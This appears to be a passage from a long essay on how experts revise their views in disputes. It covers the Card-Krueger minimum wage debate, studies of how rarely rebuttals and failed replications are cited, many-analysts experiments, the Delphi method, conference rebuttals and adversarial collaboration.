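Most of this gain comes from the decline in Pennsylvania, so the result depends heavily on whether the 79 Pennsylvania restaurants were typical. Card and Krueger could partly check this by looking at New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5 or more and so had little reason to react to the new law. Those restaurants lost 2.16 workers on average, almost the same as the Pennsylvania restaurants, while the New Jersey restaurants that had been paying $4.25 grew.

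David Neumark and William Wascher objected to the telephone survey. In *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, they used payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same four chains. Changes in employment varied three times as much in the survey data as in the payroll data, which suggested that many of the survey answers were wrong. For comparable restaurants, the survey data implied that employment in New Jersey rose 17.6% relative to Pennsylvania (an elasticity of 0.93), while the payroll data implied that it fell 4.6% (an elasticity of −0.24).

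The *American Economic Review* published this criticism in 2000 alongside an answer by Card and Krueger, also titled *Minimum Wages and Employment*. They obtained the records employers file for unemployment insurance, which cover every restaurant in the chosen chains and don't rely on a manager's memory. These showed a gain of 1.1 workers per restaurant in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania, compared with 2.4 in the original survey when they counted workers the same way. In most versions of the analysis, the difference was small and statistically insignificant. The official figures also varied about as much as the survey answers, which largely answers the complaint about noisy data.

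Card and Krueger then worked out why the other payroll sample pointed to job losses. It agreed well with their survey in New Jersey but not in Pennsylvania. Richard Berman of the Employment Policies Institute, a critic of the 1994 study, had collected the first batch of payroll records, and a single Burger King franchisee had supplied all the Pennsylvania records in that batch. Restaurants also reported their hours over different periods (weekly, biweekly or monthly), and adjusting for this removed the difference between the states.

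Neumark and Wascher also used state-wide figures for the restaurant and bar industry, which gave an elasticity of −0.15. Card and Krueger replaced two years of data with the government's revised figures, and the estimate shrank to −0.11. When they also measured unemployment over the same months as employment, it shrank to −0.03.

The 1996 federal minimum wage increase allowed a new test because it affected Pennsylvania but not New Jersey, where the state minimum was already higher. In *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, Card and Krueger (1998) found no sign that Pennsylvania lost jobs relative to New Jersey.

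By 2000 Card and Krueger had concluded that the 1992 increase "probably had no effect" on total employment in New Jersey's fast-food industry and might have had a small positive one. This was weaker than their original claim of a 13% gain. The two sides had agreed that payroll records were better evidence than a telephone survey, and the most complete records removed most of the surprising gain without showing a loss. Card and Krueger seem to have had the stronger case in this exchange, but evidence from one industry in one state over eight months could not settle whether minimum wage increases generally reduce employment.

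### Which places to compare

Neumark and Wascher had meanwhile been studying the whole country, using a regression they had proposed in 1992 that is now called two-way fixed effects. It compares all states over many years. It removes each state's usual level of employment and each year's national change, then checks whether employment is lower when and where the minimum wage is higher. The result is reliable only if employment in different states would have followed parallel trends without the wage increases.

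In 2010 Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich argued that distant states are often poor comparisons and that neighbouring counties on either side of a state border are fairer ones. In *Restaurant Employment, Minimum Wages, and Border Discontinuities*, Dube, Reich and colleagues (2024) give their side of what followed. Comparing all states suggested that minimum wages reduced restaurant employment, while comparing border counties suggested hardly any reduction, even though restaurant workers' earnings rose strongly.

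Neumark, J. M. Ian Salas and Wascher answered in 2014 that neighbouring areas are not better comparisons, and that using only local comparisons discards too much information. Allegretto, Dube and colleagues (2016), in *Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies*, replied that the job losses in the all-state comparison mostly reflected trends that had begun before the wage increases. They also used an automatic procedure, rather than their own judgment, to choose which state trends to correct for, and found an elasticity for teenage employment of only about 0.01 in size. In a later version of the reply, they showed that neighbouring counties resemble each other more than randomly chosen counties do.

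Around this time, econometricians found a more basic fault in two-way fixed effects. When states raise their minimum wages at different times, the regression can give some of the increases negative weight, so that a job loss in one state counts as evidence of a gain. In 2019 Doruk Cengiz, Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer instead used an event study that took each increase separately and compared the state only with places that had no increase in the surrounding years. They too found little effect on jobs.

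The next criticism accepted that comparisons should be local. Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2023), in *What's Across the Border?*, argued that two adjacent counties often belong to different local economies, and that pairing them hides job losses. They instead compared the two sides of commuting zones (areas within which people live and work) that cross a state line. Their preferred elasticity for restaurant employment was −0.24, which happens to match the figure Neumark and Wascher had reported for New Jersey.

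Dube and colleagues answered with simple arithmetic about these same zones. Between 2013 and 2019, the gap in minimum wages grew by about 14% between the states that had ever set their own minimum and those that never had. Restaurant employment in the first group fell by about 1% relative to the second, an elasticity of −0.07. Starting the comparison in 1990 gives −0.71, but much of that earlier fall in restaurant employment happened when the two groups had nearly the same minimum wage, so the minimum wage can hardly have caused it. A two-way fixed effects regression mixes all such comparisons. When Dube and colleagues dropped the data from before 2000, or ran event studies on 45 episodes of rising minimum wages, they found no clear job losses with any choice of neighbours.

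They also concede that the original border study would not have used the regression either if economists had understood its faults in 2010. They accept that commuting zones can be a useful basis for comparison, and point out that their own 2009 working paper used them.

In June 2026 the dispute moved to event studies themselves. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, re-examined the design used by Cengiz's team and a related one from a 2024 review of the field by Dube and Lindner. According to Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (2026), a post on a free-market economics blog, their main objection is that Cengiz's team divided the number of jobs by the population. Suppose a town has 1,000 jobs and 2,000 adults, and after a minimum wage increase it has 970 jobs and 1,900 adults. It has lost 30 jobs, but the share of adults with a job has risen from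 50% to 51%. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez held the population constant or simply counted jobs, the long-run elasticity went from about ±0.01 to −0.09 in one version and −0.20 in another. However, if people were leaving the town anyway, counting jobs alone would wrongly attribute the jobs that disappeared with them to the minimum wage.

### Closer estimates, the same conclusions

The table shows both sides' elasticities at three points in the dispute. Neumark and Wascher calculated the first positive figure from Card and Krueger's survey data.

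| Jobs in question | Side that sees little or no job loss | Side that sees job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food in New Jersey, 1992 | +0.93 | −0.24 |
| Restaurants in commuting zones that cross state lines | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| Low-wage jobs, measured with event studies | −0.01 to +0.01 | −0.09 to −0.20 |

The two sides' estimates began more than a point apart and are now about 0.2 apart or less. The comparison is rough because the rows cover different workers and periods, and most of the narrowing happened when the large positive estimate dropped out. Still, nobody in the recent rounds defends an effect near +0.9, and Dube and colleagues' event studies rule out the largest losses implied by the commuting-zone paper.

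The economists also agree on more of the method than they used to. In 2014 Neumark rejected the claim that neighbouring areas make better comparisons, but by 2023 he was using them. By 2026 both sides were running event studies. Each of these changes responded to a specific fault that someone had pointed out in print.

The two sides' summaries of the evidence have hardly moved. Dube and colleagues report that their better method "yields the same conclusion" as in 2010, and Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez put "Same Old Answer" in their title. Part of the disagreement is over words. With an elasticity of −0.1, raising the minimum wage by 20% would eliminate 2,000 of every 100,000 jobs, which one economist can call a small effect and another can call job loss while agreeing on every number. But part of it is substantive, because an elasticity of zero and one of −0.2 would have quite different consequences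 for low-paid workers.

Chalmers observed that philosophers can nearly always find another premise to deny. The economists have done something similar, moving the disagreement from the survey to the choice of neighbours, then to the regression, and then to the population figures. Unlike the philosophers, they gave up some of the old premises on the way. This was progress, but it made the dispute harder to judge from outside. A reader in 1994 needed to understand four averages, while a reader today has to decide whether falling population is a result of the policy or a separate factor to correct for.

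Economists outside the dispute seem to have changed their views, although press coverage is weak evidence of this. Card and Krueger noted in 1994 that studies from the 1970s had usually found the job losses that theory predicted. Jayakumar (2026), in *The 30-Year Debate Over the Minimum Wage Is Still Not Settled*, collects later coverage, including a *Wall Street Journal* article that describes the 1994 paper as having destroyed that consensus. In November 2025 *The Economist* reported that economists were getting "cold feet" about high minimum wages. If both articles are right, many economists first became less confident that minimum wages reduce employment, and some have since become more worried about large increases. Economists have also changed their methods. Dube and colleagues list a growing number of researchers who have abandoned two-way fixed effects for event studies.

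### How readers respond to rebuttals

The minimum wage dispute is unusually prominent, and most published rebuttals get far less attention. In 2011 Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn examined seven well-known fisheries papers and the 24 rebuttals to them. Other researchers had cited the originals 2,982 times and the rebuttals 323 times, according to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice*. On average, an original received 17 times as many citations per year as a rebuttal. Citations to the originals did not fall after the rebuttals came out, and The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, reports that only 5% of those citations were critical.

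Researchers who cited a rebuttal were more cautious about the original paper. Banobi and colleagues scored each citing paper's attitude on a scale where 5 meant full support for the original and 3 meant neutrality. In a passage quoted by Botgadget (2016), they report that citing a rebuttal was associated with a drop from 5 to 3. However, 8% of the papers that cited a rebuttal presented it as supporting the paper it criticized.

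This does not prove that the rebuttals changed anyone's mind, because people who already doubted a paper were probably more likely to look for criticism of it. Staying neutral may also have been reasonable for a reader who knew only that specialists disagreed. The researchers themselves were hardly neutral about which side was right, since Hilborn had written three of the rebuttals to one of these papers.

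In that paper, published in 2006, Boris Worm and colleagues projected that all the world's fisheries would collapse by 2048. Branch (2013), in *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, read 664 papers that cited it and found that only 11% mentioned the projection. The projection appeared in 1 of 55 papers by the original authors and 72 of 609 papers by other people. Authors working alone mentioned it in 28% of their papers, and teams of ten or more in 2%. Branch's explanation is that people who knew about the controversy avoided the claim, while people in distant fields kept repeating it.

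The original authors may never have cared much about the projection, which featured more heavily in the press release than in the paper, and dropping a claim doesn't amount to admitting it was wrong. But if Branch is right, the disputants responded to the criticism more than many of their readers did. Worm and Hilborn later stopped exchanging rebuttals and led a joint study of the world's fisheries.

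The same neglect appears in a much larger sample. In *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) collected more than 3,000 critical letters, which are short articles that a journal publishes to criticise a particular paper. The letters came from *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and a group of physics journals. The researchers matched each criticised paper with a similar paper from the same journal that had about as many citations but no letter. Over the next three years, the criticised papers gained citations about as quickly as the others in nearly every comparison. The one exception was in some of the physics journals, where criticised papers tended to gain slightly more.

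Chen and colleagues think most readers never saw the letters. At first, only 10% to 15% of the papers citing a criticised article also cited the letter, and the share declined over time. The papers that cited both tended to be on closely related subjects. The original authors' replies got even less attention. Few people therefore follow a dispute through several rounds, and comments made before publication, as in peer review, have the advantage of being able to change the paper everyone else will read.

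### Failed replications and flagged papers

Coupé and Reed (2021), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, found no sign that economics studies were cited less after a failed replication, in which researchers repeat a study and do not get the original result. A failed replication ought to be harder to dismiss than a critical letter, which readers may ignore because it is only an argument. Coupé and Reed examined 204 studies that someone had tried to replicate. The replication contradicted the original in 111 cases, supported it in 41 and gave a mixed result in 52. To estimate the effect on citations, they compared as many of these studies as they could with others that had similar citation histories.

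The results in psychology are less clear. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 articles and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied a larger sample of 228 papers with failed replications and found that citations declined by 14% on average, and that the decline grew with time. In their model, a typical paper went from about 24 citations a year to 21.

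These estimates are compatible if the real effect is modest and the smaller study could not detect it reliably. But Clark and colleagues compared each paper's citations with the pattern expected for its age, not with a group of papers that had no failed replication, so the decline they found could partly reflect psychologists' growing distrust of older research in general. Even if failed replications caused the whole decline, most of the citations remained.

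Official warnings can also come too late to affect citations. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes an analysis of 172 papers on clinical trials by the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. Journals had retracted 23 of them, published expressions of concern about 38 and attached other notices to 41, while the remaining 70 had no warning. Citations to papers with and without warnings rose and fell in much the same way, peaking about four to five years after publication. Journals took five years on average to publish a warning, and by then citations to many of the papers had already peaked.

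This was one researcher's work, and Jodi Schneider, an information scientist whom Retraction Watch consulted, doubts that the result holds more widely. *Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022), a broader study, supports her doubt. It compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number of others. Average citations to the retracted papers fell from about five a year to two, while those to the comparison papers rose from four to five. Researchers evidently can respond to bad news about a paper. But with a retraction, unlike a rebuttal, a journal has already decided the matter, and the reader doesn't have to weigh two sets of arguments.

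### Why citations are a poor measure of belief

Someone can cite a paper without believing its main claim. In Branch's sample, 40% of the citing papers referred to the link between biodiversity and the benefits people get from the sea, which critics of the 2048 projection could accept. People may also cite a paper to criticize it. Clark and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 12% of the citations made after a failed replication were negative and explicitly mentioned the failure. Other authors copy references from earlier papers without closely reading the cited work, so their citations are very little evidence of what they believe.

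A successful rebuttal can also have few citations, so a low count doesn't show that it failed. A scientist who commented on The Scholarly Kitchen's post pointed out that people in some fields stop citing a discredited paper altogether, and then have no reason to cite the rebuttal. This can't easily explain the fisheries results, because citations to the original papers held up.

Asking people what they believe is a better test. Chen and colleagues cite research in which scientists revised their beliefs about a study after seeing a replication that contradicted it. This finding and the low visibility of critical letters suggest that rebuttals often fail because few people read them, but are weaker evidence about whether rebuttals persuade those who do. A judge who must read both sides is much better placed than the typical author who cites a disputed paper. The minimum wage dispute suggests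 that such a judge could learn a lot about which estimates to discard but still have trouble choosing among the rest.

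## Experts who read each other's written comments and revise

Most researchers who cite a disputed paper never read the rebuttals, so citation counts can't show how people respond to objections they have read. Some studies test this directly. The organisers give experts a question, send everyone written comments, and record how the answers change between rounds.

### One dataset and 164 finance teams

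Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Standard Errors*, gave 164 teams of finance researchers the same 720 million records of trades in a European stock-index future. Each team estimated the average yearly change in six features of the market, such as its efficiency and the share of trading that brokers did for clients. The experiment had four stages:

1. Each team analysed the data in secret and wrote a short paper.
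2. Each team received written comments from two anonymous reviewers, and could revise its estimates.
3. Each team read the five papers that reviewers had rated most highly, without the authors' names, and could revise again.
4. Each team gave its final estimates, which no longer had to come from its own code. It could simply adopt a figure from one of the five papers.

The study measures disagreement by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. On market efficiency, the median team initially found a decline of 1.1% a year, and the interquartile range was 6.7 percentage points, about twice what a typical team's own margin of error would suggest. Menkveld and colleagues offered the teams cash prizes for predicting the standard deviation of the estimates, and the average guess was 72% too low. If a judge consults only one expert, that expert is therefore likely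 to understate how much other experts would disagree.

Averaged over the six questions, the interquartile range of the estimates was 7.2 points at the first stage and 47% smaller by the last. The band containing the middle 80% of estimates shrank by 68%. No single stage produced a clearly significant reduction, so the data can't show whether the reviewers' comments or the five top papers narrowed the estimates more. Every team went through every stage, so there was no comparison group that had extra time but no feedback, and some of the narrowing could come from teams finding their own mistakes.

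It is harder to tell whether the final estimates were more accurate, because Menkveld and colleagues had no correct figures to compare them with. They write that "there simply is no right path in an absolute sense". But some early estimates were surely wrong. One team reported that market efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year. Absurd figures often came from averaging daily percentage changes. If a quantity halves one day and doubles the next, it ends where it began, but its average daily change is +25%, which adds up to more than 6,000% over a year of trading. In one comparison of methods based on percentage changes, the median estimate was −23,000% a year from daily data, −200% from monthly data and −4.56% from yearly data. Anyone who sees this arithmetic should accept the correction, and it is encouraging that the extreme estimates moved the most.

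Other differences could not be fixed this way. Almost all analyses that compared price movements over seconds with movements over minutes found that the market had become less efficient, while about half of those that compared days with months found that it had become more efficient. Teams also had to decide whether to count a growing loss as a positive or a negative percentage change, and 21% chose positive. If everyone adopts the convention of the five top papers on such points, the estimates will move closer together without becoming more accurate.

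Papers that reviewers rated higher did have more similar results. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a spread in results one third smaller. Careful work may lead people to similar answers, but reviewers may also just have preferred conventional methods.

An experiment with AI systems gives more reason to suspect imitation. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, put 150 AI agents through the first three stages of a similar study, using data on an American stock fund. Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. Although 42% of the agents changed their measure, they moved away from the median at least as often as toward it. Reading the five top-rated reports reduced the spread by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure.

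Some of these changes involved little analysis. On the question about trading volume, agents that measured volume in dollars had found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares had found a decline of 4.6%. Both can be right, because dollar volume and share volume are different quantities. After reading the top reports, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Human researchers may be less inclined to copy, but the final stage of the finance study explicitly allowed them to.

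### Agreement on a conclusion but not on a number

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Each team described its method and received comments from about five other teams. The organisers hid all the results until the teams had revised their analyses, which made copying harder.

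The final estimates of the darkest-skinned players' odds of a red card still ranged from 11% lower than the lightest-skinned players' odds to almost three times as high. The median estimate was 31% higher, and 20 of the 29 teams found a statistically significant increase. The full range somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, since 24 teams put the increase between zero and 50%, and the two largest estimates were very imprecise. However, unlike in the finance study, the analyses that other experts rated highly varied as much as the rest.

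The teams then read each other's results and discussed them by email. This exposed a problem with the analyses that adjusted for a player's club or league. The dataset recorded only the club and league at the time of collection, while the red cards came from whole careers. The organisers asked the ten teams that had made these adjustments to rerun their analyses without them, and let each team choose which version to keep.

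Silberzahn and colleagues also asked the team leaders at four points to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely it was that referees gave more red cards to darker-skinned players. The standard deviation of their answers was 0.84 at the start and 0.88 after the first round of analysis. It rose to 1.20 when they submitted their final analyses, after reading written comments on their methods, and fell to 0.70 after the teams had seen and discussed each other's results. By then 78% of the analysts agreed that there was a positive relationship whose cause was unknown. The written comments on methods had not brought the leaders' beliefs closer together, which happened only after the discussion of results.

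A larger project in sociology found even less agreement. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and had some opportunity to see and discuss each other's plans. Their estimated effects ranged from large and negative to large and positive. Breznau and colleagues coded every decision they could identify, but this still left more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained.

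In a published rebuttal, *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the project's teams had not really tested one hypothesis. They could choose between measures of immigration and among six measures of policy support, covering areas as different as pensions, housing and jobs. Immigration might well affect support for one area and not another. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agreed that hypotheses should be specified carefully, but said they had wanted to see what researchers do with a typical hypothesis and dataset, not to find the best test. Both points can be right, and together they suggest that experts sometimes fail to converge because each has answered a slightly different question. When that happens, the most useful comment is often a request to define the question.

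### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. It is meant to keep the benefits of group discussion without letting senior or talkative people dominate. The experts never meet. Each sends an estimate to an organiser, often with written reasons. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the estimates, typically the median and range, and any reasons given, all without names. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much. The group's answer is usually the median of the last round's estimates.

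Suppose five engineers estimate the cost of a tunnel at $2 billion, $3 billion, $3 billion, $4 billion and $9 billion. The fifth explains that the route crosses a geological fault. If the others find this convincing, they will raise their estimates. If the fifth engineer gives more weight to the median of $3 billion than to the fault, he or she will lower the $9 billion estimate instead. The spread shrinks in both cases, but the group gets closer to the right answer only in the first.

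In an early RAND experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody has been able to check these estimates against a real outcome, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers became more accurate as they converged.

Other studies used questions with known answers. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright found that final-round Delphi estimates were more accurate than a simple average of independent first estimates in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Delphi was also more accurate than ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. It did not consistently beat other structured procedures. Many of the studies used students answering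 general-knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to specialists.

In a 1991 review, Fred Woudenberg found no good evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods. He attributed most of the consensus to the pressure to conform that participants feel when they see the group's figures. A 1971 exercise supports this explanation. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant gave participants false feedback about one item, and the participants' ratings moved toward the false figure.

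A 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright helped to separate conformity from persuasion. Participants saw either statistics about the group's forecasts or the reasons other people gave. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. If this holds generally, sharing reasons improves accuracy more than sharing statistics does, even though forecasts converge more slowly.

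The same research may explain how a Delphi group can improve even when some members only follow the median. Members whose first estimates are most accurate tend to change them least, while less accurate members move toward the group and so, on average, toward the better-informed members. In a Delphi group, reluctance to revise is therefore slight evidence of accuracy. It is probably weaker evidence in a public dispute, where people have reputations to protect and cannot revise anonymously. Forecasting panels, including recent ones on AI risk, have borrowed much of the Delphi procedure.

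### Reviewers and authors' rebuttals

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. At many of these, reviewers score a paper, the authors write a rebuttal, and the reviewers may then change their scores before the final decision. This is close to a single round of debate, except that each reviewer is both a critic of the paper and one of its judges.

Most peer-review scores stay the same after authors submit a rebuttal. Nihar Shah and colleagues analysed the 2016 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that reviewers changed only about a tenth of their reviews after the rebuttal. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, a 2019 study of more than 4,000 reviews from a large conference on language processing, Yang Gao and colleagues found that rebuttals had a small but statistically significant effect, mainly on borderline papers. A reviewer's final score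 depended much more on their first score and how far it was from the other reviewers' scores. An analysis of the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, had similar results, even though ICLR lets authors and reviewers reply to each other repeatedly.

One possible explanation is anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first number they gave. Ryan Liu and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 108 researchers. One group reviewed a deliberately flawed version of a paper, then saw a corrected version and could revise their scores. The other group saw only the corrected version. The flaw lowered the first group's initial scores, but their revised scores were about the same as the second group's. A trial of this size could miss a small effect, but the result suggests that reviewers will change their scores when authors fix a problem. In many real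 rebuttals, authors can only argue that the problem matters less than the reviewer thinks, or promise to fix it later.

Reviewers also respond to each other, sometimes without seeing any reasons. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues asked 277 medical-school faculty members to score research proposals, then showed them invented scores attributed to other reviewers. The faculty members changed their own scores 47% of the time. Scoring proposals differs from conference reviewing, so the comparison with NeurIPS is loose, but reviewers seem to respond to peers' scores alone at least as readily as to authors' written arguments.

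Who spoke first had no detectable effect on decisions in a trial at the 2020 meeting of ICML, a third machine-learning conference. Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues randomly varied whether a supportive or a critical reviewer opened the discussion of a paper, and the trial covered more than 1,500 papers. Moving toward a colleague's score can be sensible, since the colleague may have noticed something the reviewer missed. Nobody has an independent record of which papers deserved acceptance, so these studies can't show whether the changes made the scores better.

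### When people can recognise the right answer

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that most people get wrong. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Many people choose E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could.

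In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, only 9% of 32 students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of 20 groups of five or six. If students in groups start out no better than those working alone, a group of this size has roughly a 40% chance of including someone who already knows the answer. Many more groups than that succeeded, so some probably worked out the answer together. A majority vote before the discussion would nearly always have been wrong.

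Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier tested in 2014 whether confidence, rather than argument, explains such results. They gave people written arguments against their answers to reasoning puzzles. Many switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and hardly anyone switched the other way. Those who were very confident in a wrong answer were as likely to switch as those who were unsure. In groups, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants then solved a new problem of the same kind on their own, which they could not have done if they had merely deferred.

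These puzzles are demonstrable questions. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out the conditions for demonstration in 1986. The group must agree on a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to find the answer within it. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. The finance teams met these conditions when the issue was how percentages add up, but they had no agreed system for choosing a measure of market efficiency. Philosophers who disagree about Newcomb's problem also fail the first condition, because they disagree about the principle of rational choice.

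A question can also be demonstrable in principle for years before anyone finds the demonstration. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which states roughly that problems with many constraints can be extremely hard to solve even if a poor approximation would do (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). In one version, each point in a network is given a colour, and each link has a rule under which the colour at one end permits exactly one colour at the other. The conjecture implies that, with enough colours, no efficient method can reliably distinguish networks in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from those in which only 1% can, unless P = NP.

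Experts had good reasons on both sides. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for the problem that was faster than many people thought possible if the conjecture were true. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a weaker version. Specialists accepted both theorems but kept disagreeing about the conjecture, because neither result settled it.

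On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI model's proof of a conjecture, along with a version that the proof-checking program Lean had verified. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), many specialists had doubted the conjecture, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, never did. A day after the release, no human seemed to understand the proof yet. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she needed AI's help to read it.

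In the card puzzle, someone who hears why the 7 matters can follow the whole argument. A specialist who doubted Khot's conjecture, by contrast, could accept it without following the proof, provided that Lean works correctly and the formal statement matches the conjecture. The judge needs to understand the question well enough to check that match, but doesn't need to understand the thousands of steps in the proof.

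The same release also showed how accurate experts' guesses had been. Aaronson reports that hardly anyone had seriously doubted one of the newly proved results, that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. But the answer to the unitary synthesis problem, a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, was the opposite of what most specialists expected. An outsider who followed the majority would have been wrong about unitary synthesis.

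## Rival scientists who design a study together

The finance teams and the referee analysts read each other's comments, but each team still chose its own method, and much of their disagreement came from those choices. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design one study together and commit to their predictions before they see the data. This makes it harder for the side whose predictions fail to claim that the other side used the wrong method.

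### How the method works

Parker (2024), in *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, describes the core of the method, and individual projects have added safeguards. A full version has five steps:

1. The two sides write down exactly what they disagree about. Sometimes they find that they have been using one word for two different things.
2. They agree on a study. Each side predicts the result and says which results would count against its own theory. Many projects now register these predictions publicly.
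3. They appoint an arbiter whom both sides trust. The arbiter settles arguments about the design, keeps a record of what everyone agreed to, and sometimes analyses the data.
4. They collect the data, or ask neutral laboratories to do it.
5. They publish the results jointly, whichever side did better. If they still disagree about what the results mean, each side can write its own discussion.

Two engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is safe could agree to load it gradually and measure how far it bends. Beforehand, the one who thinks it is safe would say how much bending would make her doubt it, and the one who doesn't would say how little would make him trust it.

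The method works only if the two sides expect different observations. It can't help with Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers and two-boxers expect the same results. Parker also thinks it would be hard to use on moral controversies, where facts and values are hard to separate and scientists are not the only people with relevant knowledge.

### Kahneman's case against rebuttals

In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains why he came to prefer joint studies to the usual sequence of critique, reply and rejoinder, which he calls "angry science". In his experience, critics often caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature, and claim to have destroyed the whole position, while authors rarely concede anything in their replies. One critic, Gerd Gigerenzer, had been attacking Kahneman's work for 37 years. Kahneman felt that scoring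 points made him less objective too, and he disliked it so much that he stopped answering hostile papers.

Rebuttals also leave both sides free to choose their own experiments. Kahneman thinks researchers tend to choose experiments likely to support their theory, without noticing. An opponent will push for the experiments most likely to contradict it. In all three experimental collaborations Kahneman joined, the results were messy and both sides made predictions that failed. He was disappointed at first, but later decided the outcome was good because it exposed weaknesses in both theories.

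Kahneman did not expect the method to change many minds. About forty years before the lecture, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He designed experiments, and she agreed in advance that the results he expected would contradict her theory. He got those results, but within minutes she would find a plausible way to fit them to her theory. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory and the result went against him.

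Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to reason backward from a result than forward from a theory. Before the experiment, a theorist provisionally accepts the test as fair because reconciling the theory with an unwelcome result would require an extra assumption that is hard to think of. After seeing the result, the theorist knows what that assumption has to explain and can find it quickly. Kahneman later published a protocol with Ralph Hertwig and Barbara Mellers that allows for this by having participants accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive and letting each side then propose another experiment.

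An assumption added late may still be true, and the second experiment can test it. But because the predictions are on record, readers can see which assumptions came late, which is often impossible in an ordinary exchange of rebuttals. Kahneman's main hope was that if one side kept refining its theory while the other kept making excuses, these readers would eventually notice, even if the theorist making excuses did not. He saw something similar after other researchers failed to replicate many studies of behavioural priming, such as one in which people walked more slowly after thinking about old age. The original researchers never conceded, but graduate students learned not to stake their careers on the subject.

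### Two of Kahneman's own disputes

In 2001, Hertwig and Kahneman published a joint study of a well-known reasoning error, with Mellers as arbiter. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described to people a woman named Linda who sounds like a feminist. Many thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that people avoid this error when asked about frequencies. If 5 out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, it is fairly obvious that at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. He also suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group.

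The two sides ran shared experiments, and each got some predictions wrong, but they still read the results differently. Kahneman recalls that the work took a long time and was sometimes unpleasant, because both men wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. They argued about exactly what they had predicted, so their protocol has the arbiter keep records. They ended up on cordial terms, and readers at least had one set of experiments that both sides had accepted as fair.

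A later dispute, about income and happiness, ended in agreement. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with household income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, found that happiness kept rising well above that income. Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed Killingsworth's data, again with Mellers, and published the result in 2023.

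They found that average happiness rises by about the same amount each time income doubles, as Killingsworth had said. But among the unhappiest 20% of people, happiness levels off above $100,000, roughly the 2010 threshold after inflation (summarised in Arslan, 2024, *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*).

This could explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Kahneman and Deaton had used simple questions about the previous day, which were better at detecting unhappiness than at distinguishing happy people from very happy ones. Suppose 80 out of 100 people would say they were happy yesterday at any income above $50,000. More money may make them happier, but their answers would stay the same. Any rise in the average answer has to come from the other 20 people, so the average stops rising when those 20 stop getting happier.

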